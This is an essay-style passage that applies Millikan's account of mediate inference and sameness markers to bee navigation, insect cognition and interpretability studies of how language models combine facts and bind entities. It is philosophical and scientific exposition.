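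A map alone can't guide a bee, because it doesn't show which way to fly from where the bee is. Adding a mark for the bee, like the aeroplane on an airline cabin's map screen, isn't enough, because something has to keep the mark in the right place. The bee must identify a place on its map with a place it perceives. It then acts on two representations that overlap in content, and the place they share serves as the middle term of an inference. By Millikan's criterion this is mediate inference, a conclusion she welcomes.

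Vectors make the argument clearer. Write each position as metres east and metres north.

1. The bee sees a tree 100 m to the west, at (−100, 0).
2. On the bee's map, the hive lies at (300, 400) from a tree.
3. If this is the same tree, the hive lies at (−100, 0) + (300, 400) = (200, 400) from the bee.
4. The bee can fly about 447 m straight home, even if it has never taken that route.

Neither vector alone would get the bee home. Adding them makes sense only if the first ends at the tree where the second begins, and the numbers don't show whether it does.

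Suppose instead that the tree the bee sees is a different one, 500 m east of the tree on its map. The bee is right that there is a tree 100 m to the west, and its map is also accurate. But the hive is at (−300, 400) from the bee, so when the bee flies (200, 400), it ends up 500 m east of the hive. Wherever it starts, a bee that confuses these two trees will miss the hive by the distance between them. Its only mistake is to treat the two trees as one, as when Millikan combined true reports about two different people called Dr Peters.

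The bee also has to recognise places when it makes its map, because it can position a new landmark only by relating it to landmarks already on it. If it used the wrong tree as its reference point, it would mark the new landmark 500 m out of place, and could later go wrong even when it recognised everything correctly.

A bee could do all this without thinking about its thoughts. It might not even have a purely descriptive map. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan says that if a bee uses a mark for nectar only to fly there and collect it, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation. More recently, in *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, she has suggested that animals such as mice learn how to do things but never that something is the case. This seems to conflict with her earlier description of the bee as gathering facts about the objective world. She could perhaps reconcile the two by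 saying that a map can record where a tree is without amounting to the thought that the tree is there, since a map has no subject and predicate.

### Whether honeybees have maps

A honeybee that has found food tells other bees where it is by dancing in the hive. She waggles along a line on the vertical comb, and the angle between this line and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun. The longer each waggle lasts, the further away the food is. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* (2025) reports that the relation is roughly linear from less than 100 m to more than a kilometre, although its slope varies between environments. So a dance gives the other bees a vector from the hive to the food.

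A bee leaving the hive can use this vector without a map. It can also get back by path integration, keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has travelled. To test whether bees know more than this, researchers carry them somewhere else in the dark.

In 1986, James Gould trained bees to visit a feeding site, caught them as they left the hive and released them at a different place. They flew towards the feeding site instead of in the direction they would have taken from the hive, and Gould concluded that they had a mental map. Fred Dyer repeated the test in 1991 and found that bees took such shortcuts only if they could see landmarks from the release point that they knew from their usual route. Those bees could have reached the site by heading for a familiar landmark, such as a hill, without needing a map.

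Randolf Menzel's group later followed displaced bees with harmonic radar, which tracks a small transponder attached to the bee. In one design, described in *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019), the researchers trained bees to fly between the hive and a feeder several hundred metres away, caught them as they left the feeder, and released them elsewhere in an area they had explored. Each bee first flew the vector that would have taken it from the feeder to the hive, then searched for a while. Finally, from a place where it could see neither the hive nor the feeder, it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive.

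This doesn't prove that the bees had a map, because they might have stored a view of each landmark together with a vector from there to the hive. A bee that recognised the landmark could then fly the vector, just as a hiker can follow a signpost without a map. The difference between having a map and having stored vectors matters for Millikan's argument, as the example with the tree shows.

| How the bee finds its way | What it does 100 m east of the tree | If it mistakes another tree for this one |
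|---|---|---|
| It joins a map to what it sees | Flies 447 m straight to the hive | Misses by 500 m |
| It has stored a home vector for the tree | Flies 100 m to the tree, then 500 m to the hive | Misses by 500 m |
| It uses path integration alone | Flies straight home if it got there by itself, but goes wrong if somebody carried it | The mistake has no effect |

If a bee missed the hive after seeing the wrong tree, that would show that it had used the tree, but not that it had a map. A direct flight from an unfamiliar spot would be better evidence of a map, but the bee might still have stored vectors for so many views that one of them was for somewhere close by.

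*Way finding in displaced clock shifted bees* (2014), from Menzel's group, reports a test of the stored-vector hypothesis. Bees use the sun as a compass, so they have to allow for the time of day. The sun's direction changes by an average of 15 degrees an hour, so a bee whose internal clock was four hours slow would be wrong by about 60 degrees. If it flew a home vector of 500 m, it would end up about 500 m from the hive. The researchers used a general anaesthetic to shift the bees' clocks. The bees made a mistake on their first flight after release, but once they had discovered it they flew home as fast and as accurately as other bees, so they can't have been using home vectors that depended on the sun.

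Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that this still wasn't convincing evidence for a map. The bees could have steered by familiar views, such as the shape of the skyline, which don't depend on a bee's internal clock. Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to Cheung et al*, maintained that a map was still the best interpretation. Both sides have a point. The experiment rules out one specific alternative, and no experiment can rule out every more elaborate one, but the map hypothesis has to be tested against the best version of its rivals.

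Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial neural network that navigates without a cognitive map. It combines path integration with a bank of separate memories, each tied to a landmark. The network contains information about the simulated insect's absolute position, but only the path-integration part can use it, and it can't be combined with the landmark memories. The insect could still take shortcuts and do several other things that people had taken as signs of a map. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026) describes a related approach in a physical robot. The robot makes a short flight around its home and trains a small network to turn each camera image directly into a vector home. It can then estimate the way home from any view in that area without a map.

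### Vectors that share an end

Dhein (2023) reports that several honeybee researchers say they have lost sight of what is at stake in this debate. Some commentators blame confusion over definitions, but Dhein argues that the rival groups largely agree about what having a map would involve. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (2024) similarly says that most investigators expect a map to put several locations in one coordinate system, so the animal can work out a path between any two of them. With such a map, a bee could travel between any two of ten places after learning ten positions instead of 45 separate routes.

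The same review describes an intermediate case, a "vector map", in which an animal has several fixed points and vectors but doesn't represent the whole area in a single frame. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied bumblebees that foraged on foot, over much shorter distances than a flying bee covers. The bees stored several vectors in long-term memory and could recall them at a familiar place to get home. The researchers call both abilities fundamental requirements of a vector-based map, and describe their result as a plausible foundation for more complex navigation rather than as proof of it.

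An animal can make a mediate inference by combining two vectors that share a starting point. Suppose a bee knows a feeder at (0, 500) from the hive and then follows a dance for food at (300, 500). By subtracting the first vector from the second, it can work out that the new food lies at (300, 0) from the feeder. The middle term is the hive, where both vectors start. *Navigation outside of the box* reports that bees take shortcuts between places they have visited and places they have learned about from a dance, and that how often they do so depends on the distances and angles involved. So a bee that can combine its vectors could satisfy Millikan's criterion even if Cruse and Wehner are right that it has no overall map. Their model, however, doesn't allow the bee to combine its landmark memories in this way.

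In a recent experiment, researchers caught bees that had followed a dance but had not yet visited the food, and released them at different points in their familiar territory. The bees first flew in roughly the direction the dance had indicated, as if they were still at the hive. They then searched more towards the true location of the food than towards where the danced vector would have led from the release site. For example, if a dance indicated food 500 m north of the hive, a bee released 300 m east of the hive would first fly north, towards a point 300 m east of the food, but would then tend to search back towards the food. These bees had never flown to the food, so they couldn't have recalled a vector to it from a landmark. One explanation is that each bee combined the danced vector with its knowledge of where it was relative to the hive.

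In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), researchers caught bees leaving the hive, moved them to tunnels that set them off at an angle of up to 45 degrees, and recorded which way they flew when they came out. Bees that still head for the food must have kept their goal through the detour, but they could do this by path integration, without using landmarks.

Fixed routes probably explain much of what bees do every day. Collett, Chittka and Collett (2013) describe how bumblebees gradually link scattered patches of flowers into an efficient route. A bee on such a route needs only to recognise each patch and know where to go next. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), Menzel proposes a richer model, in which picture-like memories form a network of places, but he calls the model intuitive. Researchers still disagree about how bees combine these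 memories.

### Recognising by touch what one has seen

The snake in the story couldn't use what it saw when it was relying on touch. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi, Selene Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Lars Chittka reported in *Science* that bumblebees could. They gave bees cubes and spheres, with sugar solution in one shape and something bitter in the other. Some bees learned the difference in the light, with clear covers that stopped them touching the objects. The researchers then tested them in the dark, where they could feel the objects but not see them. They trained other bees in the dark and tested them in the light. Both groups spent longer with the shape that had held sugar.

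A bee in this experiment learned something about a shape through one sense and used it when it met the shape through the other, so the shape was the middle term. The bees didn't have to recognise a particular object, because any cube would do. They may have relied on something simpler than the whole shape, such as whether an object had corners, but they would still have had to connect the corners they saw with the corners they felt.

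An earlier experiment by another group, described in *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, used artificial flowers with scented holes arranged in a pattern. Bees that had learned a pattern by smell then preferred it when they saw it for the first time. The researchers compare this to the game of identifying an object in a bag by touch. However, they watched the bees learn and found reason to doubt that the bees traced out each pattern in full. The bees may have learned only where on a flower to expect a signal, which would also help when the signal was visible.

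*Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees* describes an experiment in which bees learned to tell circles from bars by sight, over about five foraging trips with 13 landings each, and were then tested on whether this learning carried over to flowers with patterns of warmth. Such transfer is hard to explain by a direct link between one sensation and one response, since the bees learned the response to a different sensation. It is easier to explain if evolution has built some links between the senses in advance, and this would still count as coidentifying on Millikan's account.

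### Whether insects can put two lessons together

Animals can't tell us whether they draw conclusions like Ben's about the ages of Bill, Sam and Tom, so researchers test them with choices. They might teach an animal to choose colour A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offer it B and D, which it has never seen together. Choosing B is called transitive inference. The animal can't do this just by counting successes, because B and D were each the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another.

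Honeybees failed such a test in an experiment published in 2004. They had learned with visual patterns and sugar, and they showed no preference between B and D. The researchers suggested that the bees' memory was too limited, because the last pair the bees had learned strongly influenced their choices. In 2019 Elizabeth Tibbetts and colleagues reported that paper wasps passed. The wasps learned to avoid the colour in each pair that came with an electric shock, and then chose B over D more often than chance. Tibbetts's group suggested that the wasps' social life might explain the difference, because paper wasps must keep track of who dominates whom.

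But the wasps needn't have reasoned from one pair to the next. Suppose a wasp gives each colour a single score, and adjusts the scores after each trial until the right colour in every pair scores higher. The scores might end up as 5 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C, 2 for D and 1 for E. The wasp then chooses B over D because 4 is more than 2, without thinking about C.

Even this wasp has to treat C as the same colour in both lessons. If it kept one score for C when it appeared with B and another for C when it appeared with D, the lessons would put B above the first score and D below the second, which wouldn't settle how B ranks against D. So the simple mechanism needs no chain of reasoning, but it still needs C to link the two lessons while the wasp is learning, though not when it finally chooses. The honeybees must have recognised the patterns from one trial to the next to learn the pairs, so their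 failure doesn't show that they couldn't recognise C. They may have been unable to keep all four lessons in memory at once.

### The fruit fly's compass

The brain of a fruit fly contains a ring of cells that works like a compass. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and the patch moves round as the fly turns. In the light, the fly can use what it sees to keep the compass up to date, but in the dark it has to rely on its own movements, and errors build up. No part of the ring stands for north from birth. When two flies face the same bright bar, the active patch may be in different places, so each fly has to learn which view goes with which position on the ring.

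In 2019, two groups reported in *Nature* how this happens. Yvette Fisher and colleagues showed that a fly's experience in virtual surroundings changes the strength of the connections from visual cells to compass cells. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate compass cells directly while the fly looked at a scene, which moved the active patch to a new position. When they stopped after a few minutes, the compass kept its new alignment with the scene.

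This is close to the experiment that Millikan's account of sameness markers calls for, because Kim's group changed the pairing and found that the system carried on with the wrong one. (It was wrong only in relation to the fly's earlier alignment. For a fly in a new place, one alignment is as good as another as long as it stays constant.)

In 2024, Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues traced a later step, in which the fly uses its compass to steer. They found cells whose activity indicates the direction the fly is trying to go, and others that compare this goal with its current heading. By artificially activating the goal cells, they could make flies turn and walk in a chosen direction. If the heading is 30 degrees and the goal is 90 degrees, the fly should turn 60 degrees to the right. This works only if the fly measures both angles from the same zero. If the zeros were 40 degrees apart, the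 fly would walk 40 degrees off course, just as the bee with the wrong tree missed the hive.

The fly's steering joins two representations, and the wiring between the cells determines how their zeros line up, so the fly doesn't have to find that out. Its compass depends on learning which view goes with which heading, and the fly could get that pairing wrong. A brain with a few dozen compass cells can evidently use both the built-in link and the learned one.

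### Knowing that one isn't sure

An animal that can use its representations correctly might also be able to tell when they are unreliable. Clint Perry and Andrew Barron tested this in honeybees in 2013. A bee had to judge whether a shape was above or below a line. It got sugar if it was right and bitter quinine if it was wrong, but it could also leave without choosing and move on to another trial. The bees left more often when the judgement was difficult. They also chose correctly more often when they were free to leave than when they had to choose.

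The bees may have been monitoring how certain they were. Perry and Barron pointed out that the bees may instead have learned that some displays tended to lead to quinine, and left because those displays had become unpleasant. That wouldn't require the bees to represent anything about themselves.

Even if the bees did monitor their certainty, this would be different from coidentifying. A bee could measure its certainty entirely from how strong or consistent some brain activity was, and so learn about its vehicles without learning what they represented. A bee that was unsure about a tree might sensibly fly closer, but it would still have to recognise the tree. A bee could also recognise trees very well without any sense of how reliable it was, and when it made a mistake it would fly 500 m wide of the hive without hesitating.

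### Whether the insects really represent anything

Michael Rescorla accepts that states inside a bee correspond to things outside it, but doubts that this makes the states true or false. As Ryder and colleagues report, he argues that representations belong in a scientific theory only if they help explain something. Psychologists need to talk about truth to explain what people do, whereas biologists can explain a bee's flight by describing how its internal states correspond to its surroundings. Rescorla thinks Millikan has mistaken a superficial similarity between bees and people for a deep one, and that it is up to her to show that correspondence is enough for truth.

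Millikan replies that critics like Rescorla set "invisible goalposts". They ask her to show that truth matters in explaining bees as it does in explaining people, but they give no non-circular account of what truth contributes to explanations of people. On her account, the truth of the bee's map explains how the bee's behaviour fits its surroundings, and the possibility that the map is false explains how the behaviour can fail to fit them.

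The bee with the wrong tree shows how narrow the disagreement between Rescorla and Millikan is. Both can say that the bee saw one tree, used information about another and ended up 500 m from home. Rescorla can call this a breakdown of a useful correspondence. If he also accepts that the correspondence has a biological function, which it failed to perform this time, he seems to leave out only the word "false". His objection is stronger against calling the bee's states beliefs, since they can't be negated or used for arbitrary new purposes, but Millikan agrees that they aren't beliefs.

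The critics could also question whether anything in the bee reads a map, as Peter Godfrey-Smith does for rats. Ryder and colleagues describe his discussion of a computer model of the rat's mapping system in which the map itself produces the behaviour and no separate part reads it. Millikan accepts that the parts that produce and use a representation may overlap. This seems right, but it makes her theory harder to test. If no distinct part uses the map, an experimenter has no such part to interfere with, which makes it harder to find out which pairings are controlling the animal.

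For Frances Egan, by contrast, content belongs to the theorist's description and not to the theory itself. She thinks that a computational theory of the brain specifies a mathematical function and how the brain computes it. In the bee's case, such a theory would treat certain activity as corresponding to vectors, which the brain adds. Words like "tree" and "hive" belong to what Egan calls a gloss, which shows how the calculation helps the animal in its normal surroundings. Theorists choose the gloss partly to suit what they want to explain. So on Egan's view, two researchers could describe the same signal from a frog's eye differently without disagreeing. One studying the eye might say that the signal represents a small dark moving thing, while one studying the frog's diet might say that it represents a fly.

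The bee correctly computes (−100, 0) + (300, 400) = (200, 400) whether it has the right tree or the wrong one, so the mathematics alone can't explain why it gets home in only one case. We also have to mention the trees. Egan can accept this, because the gloss is meant to connect the calculation to the surroundings. But then the gloss isn't arbitrary, since a researcher who described the two trees as one couldn't explain where the bee ended up.

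Millikan can add that the bee's ancestors got home because they paired their maps with the right places, long before anyone studied bees. This gives her a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on a theorist's interests. Egan can accept this history and still deny that it picks out a single content, since the ancestors would have done just as well whether their states represented trees, tall dark shapes or safe places to turn. To fly home, the bee doesn't need to settle which of these its states represent, as long as it pairs its states with the same one each time.

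## How artificial networks treat two internal states as being about the same thing

By Millikan's criterion, a system treats two representations as being of the same thing if it is disposed to pair them as a middle term in an inference. This is easier to test in a language model than in an insect. The internal states of an artificial neural network are numbers in a computer's memory, so anyone with access to the network can record them, change them and run it again. Researchers can do something like replacing a memory of one tree with a memory of another, which nobody can do in a bee.

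### What a probe can read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most of the models discussed here are transformers, which have a stack of layers and use a process called attention to let the computation at each token draw on earlier tokens. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Just as two numbers give a point on a plane, several thousand give a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent features of a text as directions in this space, so that the activations lie further along a direction when the feature is present.

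A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b). The probe multiplies the activations h by learned weights W, adds a constant b, and applies the function g to get its prediction ŷ.

If a probe is accurate, the activations contain information about the property. But later layers may never use that information, which could be left over from earlier processing. Millikan made the same point about brain cells that fire in synchrony.

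A large probe can learn the task itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) traces this worry to Hewitt and Liang (2019). A powerful enough classifier might learn to find the verbs in a sentence from its letters alone, but that wouldn't show that the letters represent verbs. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the common view that linear probes are safer because they reveal features the model uses. A linear probe is less likely to have learned the task itself, but its success doesn't show that the model uses the information. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form it is too simple to detect.

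Researchers can test whether a model relies on certain information by removing it from the model's activations. If the model's predictions stay the same, it probably wasn't relying on that information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study that did this with grammatical information, such as parts of speech.

### Writing in one direction and reading in another

Suppose a network has only two activations. When it receives the name "Alice", one part sets them to (0.8, 0.6). A later part, which retrieves facts about Alice, reads them by taking a dot product. It multiplies each activation by the matching number in its own list and adds the results.

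- If it reads with (0.6, 0.8), it gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The most it could get from lists of this length is 1, so it responds strongly.
- If it reads with (−0.6, 0.8), it gets 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so it doesn't respond at all.

The activations are the same in both cases. A probe that reads with (0.8, 0.6) gets 1 each time, which correctly indicates that the network has received Alice's name. In the second case, though, that information doesn't affect the part of the network that needs it.

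Suppose that the network with the second reader also writes (−0.6, 0.8) when it receives a photograph of Alice. It then represents her twice, and an investigator with two probes could label both states "Alice". But the later part responds only to the photograph, so the network can't use the name to retrieve the same facts. Ben was in a similar position with his separate thoughts of Alice and the mayor. A layer could solve this by rotating the name's state a quarter turn, from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), before passing it on. The later part would then respond to the name too, even though the two original states would still be different.

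Similar states can cause the opposite problem. If the network writes (0.6, 0.8) for Alice's sister, a part that reads with (0.6, 0.8) gets 1 for the sister and 0.96 for Alice, and will easily mistake one for the other. Real networks have far more dimensions for keeping people apart. Even so, an investigator can't tell from the similarity of two states whether a network treats them as being about the same thing, because that depends on what the rest of the network does with them.

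### From Dallas to Austin

To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would combine two facts about Texas, that it contains Dallas and that its capital is Austin. If a model first writes "Dallas is in Texas", it can use the word "Texas" in its next step. If it answers "Austin" immediately, it has either combined the facts internally or learned the answer as a single fact.

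In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", and labelled features by looking at texts that activated them. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

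The researchers then tested this account in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave completions that weren't capitals. Finally, when they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

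The swap is much better evidence than a probe, because it shows that later steps use the intermediate state to determine whose capital to name. The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. Swaps involving places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The researchers say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the sentences they try, and that they chose to present successes. So the experiment shows that a language model can make a two-step inference internally, but not how often models do.

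### Knowing both facts and failing to combine them

Models often fail at questions that require combining two facts, even when they know both. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) trained four language models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included 450 examples that combined two such facts. The models were then asked about 243 other couples, for whom they had learned only the separate facts. They recalled each fact, and they could usually name the city where a person's spouse was born if they were allowed to reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

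The models were much better at combining two facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the same prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) later tested models on questions about real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with written reasoning switched off. The researchers first checked that each model knew every fact involved. Three leading models combined two facts from memory only 37% to 64% of the time. With four or more facts, accuracy from memory was at most 12%. When the prompt instead stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 irrelevant chains of facts, the same three models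 combined two of them every time.

Models don't always combine facts in a prompt easily either. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tended to guess when a prompt included distracting premises. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models with 8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on a question with three birth years and three statements, each about two people born in the same year. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Larger or more extensively trained models evidently do better, judging by Detkov and colleagues' results.

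### Why the facts don't meet

One explanation is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. A transformer's layers run in a fixed sequence, so if the fact about Russ's marriage is in a later layer than the fact about Hay's birthplace, the model identifies Hay too late to look up where she was born. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) supports this explanation. It found that copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers. That figure assumes the best choice of layers for each question, which someone using the model wouldn't know in advance. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests instead that the copied activations just make the model more likely to recall the right thing.

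The order in which models store facts across their layers can't be the whole problem. Balesni and colleagues point out that if models stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be about 50%. They also forced one of their models to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested more directly whether a network treats two states as being about the same thing. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts, including some questions that combined two facts. To answer these questions, the network has to form a state for the entity that links the facts, as Hay links Russ to Showing. They replaced this state with one that the network had formed for the same entity while processing a different fact. Early in training, the replacement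 usually led to wrong answers. Later, the network could use either state, and its performance on new combinations of facts improved at about the same time.

Whether it could combine two facts depended on whether it had practised using the second one in a combination.

| Had the network practised combining the first fact with others? | Had it practised combining the second? | Performance on new questions |
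|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Eventually perfect |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training |
| Yes | No | Stayed near chance |
| No | No | Stayed near chance |

The researchers attribute the failures to the order of the network's layers. When the question is where Hay was born, the lower layers get from her name to the city, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. When the question is where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers get only as far as Hay, so the upper layers have to get from Hay to the city. They have not learned to do that for facts that appeared in training only on their own. The lower layers store Hay's birthplace, but they have already run by the time the network has produced a state for her.

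*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) estimated how much information transformers of different sizes could store. The results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions without writing out its reasoning, but only once if it does write it out. Probes gave no evidence of the second copy, which illustrates that a probe's failure to find something can be weak evidence that it is absent.

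Networks answer more kinds of question when they process intermediate results in the same format as the names in a question. Zhang's group made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so that the network processed both in the same way. It could then answer all four kinds of question. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed networks that run their layers twice and pass the intermediate entity to the second run in the form of an ordinary input token. Two of their three designs became almost perfect on new intermediate entities when trained only to predict answers. When the networks were trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, performance rose and then fell.

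Written reasoning probably helps for the same reason. A model that writes "Hay" turns its intermediate state into a word, then reads that word as it would if someone else had written it. The repeated word marks two steps as being about the same thing when the model couldn't connect them internally.

### Tom Smith's wife

A language model that has learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often can't name Mary Stone's husband. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the network represents Mary one way when reading her name and another way when about to produce it, and fails to connect the two representations. When they gave a transformer a single vector for each person instead of a name made of tokens, it learned to reverse facts well. In Strawson's terms, the network then had one dot for Mary and attached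 everything it learned about her to that dot.

They also describe how training can mix two people up. Suppose a layer represents Alice using the hidden activations α and her sister using β. If one training step involves both women, and nothing else changes, Alice's representation a changes by

Δa = −η(|α|² ∂L/∂a + (α · β) ∂L/∂b),

where b is the sister's representation, L measures the network's error and η is the size of the step. The first term is the correction meant for Alice. The second is the correction meant for her sister, multiplied by how much their activations overlap. With α = (0.8, 0.6) and β = (0.6, 0.8), |α|² is 1 and α · β is 0.96, so Alice's representation receives 96% of the correction meant for her sister. If the activations didn't overlap, it would receive none.

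This resembles Millikan's experience with the two Dr Peterses, except that a network can partly merge its representations of two people. Wang and Sun built a network that overcame much of the reversal curse, and found that its performance fell as more of the people in its training data shared a first or last name.

### Binding vectors

Networks also have to keep track of which facts belong to which person within a single prompt. Suppose a user writes that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France, and it can't have learned this pairing in training.

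*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that language models mark activations as being about the same thing by adding matching tags, called binding ID vectors, to them. If a text pairs Alice with France, the activations at "Alice" would be the sum of a vector for Alice and a tag for that pair, and the activations at "France" would be the sum of a vector for France and a matching tag. To answer a question about Alice, the model would look for the country with the matching tag.

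Averaging over 500 prompts gave an estimate of the difference between the first and second tags. Adding this difference at one place and subtracting it at another could swap the tags without changing the names or countries. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original prompt.

| What the researchers changed | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
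|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Swapped the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swapped the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swapped both | 97% | 99% |
| Made the same changes to both with random vectors of equal size | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both restored the original answers, because each person's tag matched the right country's again. The random vectors show that the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. Swapping the positions of the names or the countries made little difference, so the model wasn't simply relying on where they appeared in the prompt.

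The tags also worked across tasks. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from prompts about coloured shapes. The model was right 71% of the time, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and about 30% for random vectors, which was roughly chance. The tags appeared in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, though one kind of question used a different mechanism. When two tags were too close together, the model couldn't distinguish the pairs.

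This is the kind of experiment that Millikan's account of sameness markers calls for. But a tag that connects Alice with France doesn't mark two representations of one thing, since Alice isn't France. When the prompt describes a green square and a blue circle, a tag that connects "green" with "square" is more clearly a sameness marker, because both words describe the same object. In the Alice example, the model also has to match the "Alice" in the question with the "Alice" in the prompt, as a separate step.

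### More than one marker

Later experiments found that models use several mechanisms at once. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separated three of them by copying activations from one prompt into another. The first prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieved its answer, to the end of the first.

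| What the copied state might carry | Answer it would produce in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair, which is second | Jam |
| The name in the question, which is Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, which is pie | Pie |

All three answers occurred. With 20 pairs in the prompt, position determined the answer for the first and last pairs, but accounted for only about 20% of answers about those in the middle, where the model relied more on the name or the pointer. When position led the model to the wrong pair, that pair was usually next to the right one. The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a simple mathematical model, whose predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the language model's, where 1 is a perfect match. A version using position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely.

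The copied state might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it, so the researchers changed the second prompt to say that Ann loves cod, which the first prompt doesn't mention. The state copied from this prompt didn't make the model answer "cod", but the state from one layer later did. The earlier state seems to have pointed to a place in the prompt, and the first prompt had no "cod" to point to.

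These results come from nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) likewise found that position explains a small model's answers well at the ends of a list and poorly in the middle. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), researchers gradually moved the activations for a word such as "Berlin" across a plane in the model's activation space. Each cell of the plane stood for one entity and one relation, and the model's answers changed when the activations crossed from one cell into another.

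Transformers match tokens much as the toy network reads its activations. In attention, one token supplies a "query" vector, earlier tokens supply "key" vectors, and the dot product between query and key determines how much information passes from one token to the other. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the directions that match pairs by their order from those that match them by name, so researchers can alter each set independently.

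Most of these experiments use short, artificial sentences. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studies what happens when two boxes exchange contents, notes that its estimates of the tags assume models represent binding roughly linearly. If they don't, the experiments may miss part of the mechanism.

Networks develop binding tags during training, without anyone designing them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch and found that the tags developed when the training data were varied enough. The type of network mattered much less, and the tags appeared even in a simpler kind that has no attention.

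### Matching one network with another

Two networks trained separately will usually represent the same things by different lists of numbers, even if the relations among those lists are similar. One way to compare them, called relative representations, is to describe each state by its similarity to a fixed set of examples. Suppose the first network represents Alice as (0.8, 0.6) and two example people as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second network's vectors are the same but rotated by a quarter turn, so Alice is (−0.6, 0.8) and the examples are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). In both networks, the dot products of Alice's vector with the two example vectors are 0.8 and 0.6, so the two descriptions of Alice match even though her original vectors differ.

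This method requires showing both networks the same examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is a vector that summarises a text, and their system used the overall arrangement of the vectors to learn to translate one model's embeddings into another's format, without being told which ones came from the same text. The researchers warn that someone who stole a database of embeddings could use such a translation to learn about the documents behind them. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends the idea to models of different kinds of data, such as images and text, also without paired examples.

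Some arrangements of states can be matched between two networks in several equally good ways. For example, if each network had four states at the corners of a square, one square could be laid on the other in eight ways. Real embeddings are much less regular, so one match will usually be clearly the best.

Even a perfect match between two networks would show only that their states have the same place in two structures, not what either state represents. Suppose one model is trained on everything written on Earth before 1750, and another on everything written on Twin Earth before the same date. The texts are the same word for word, so the models could be identical, and any translation would pair their states for "water". If content externalism applies to these models, the first model's state is about H2O and the second's is about a different liquid, XYZ.

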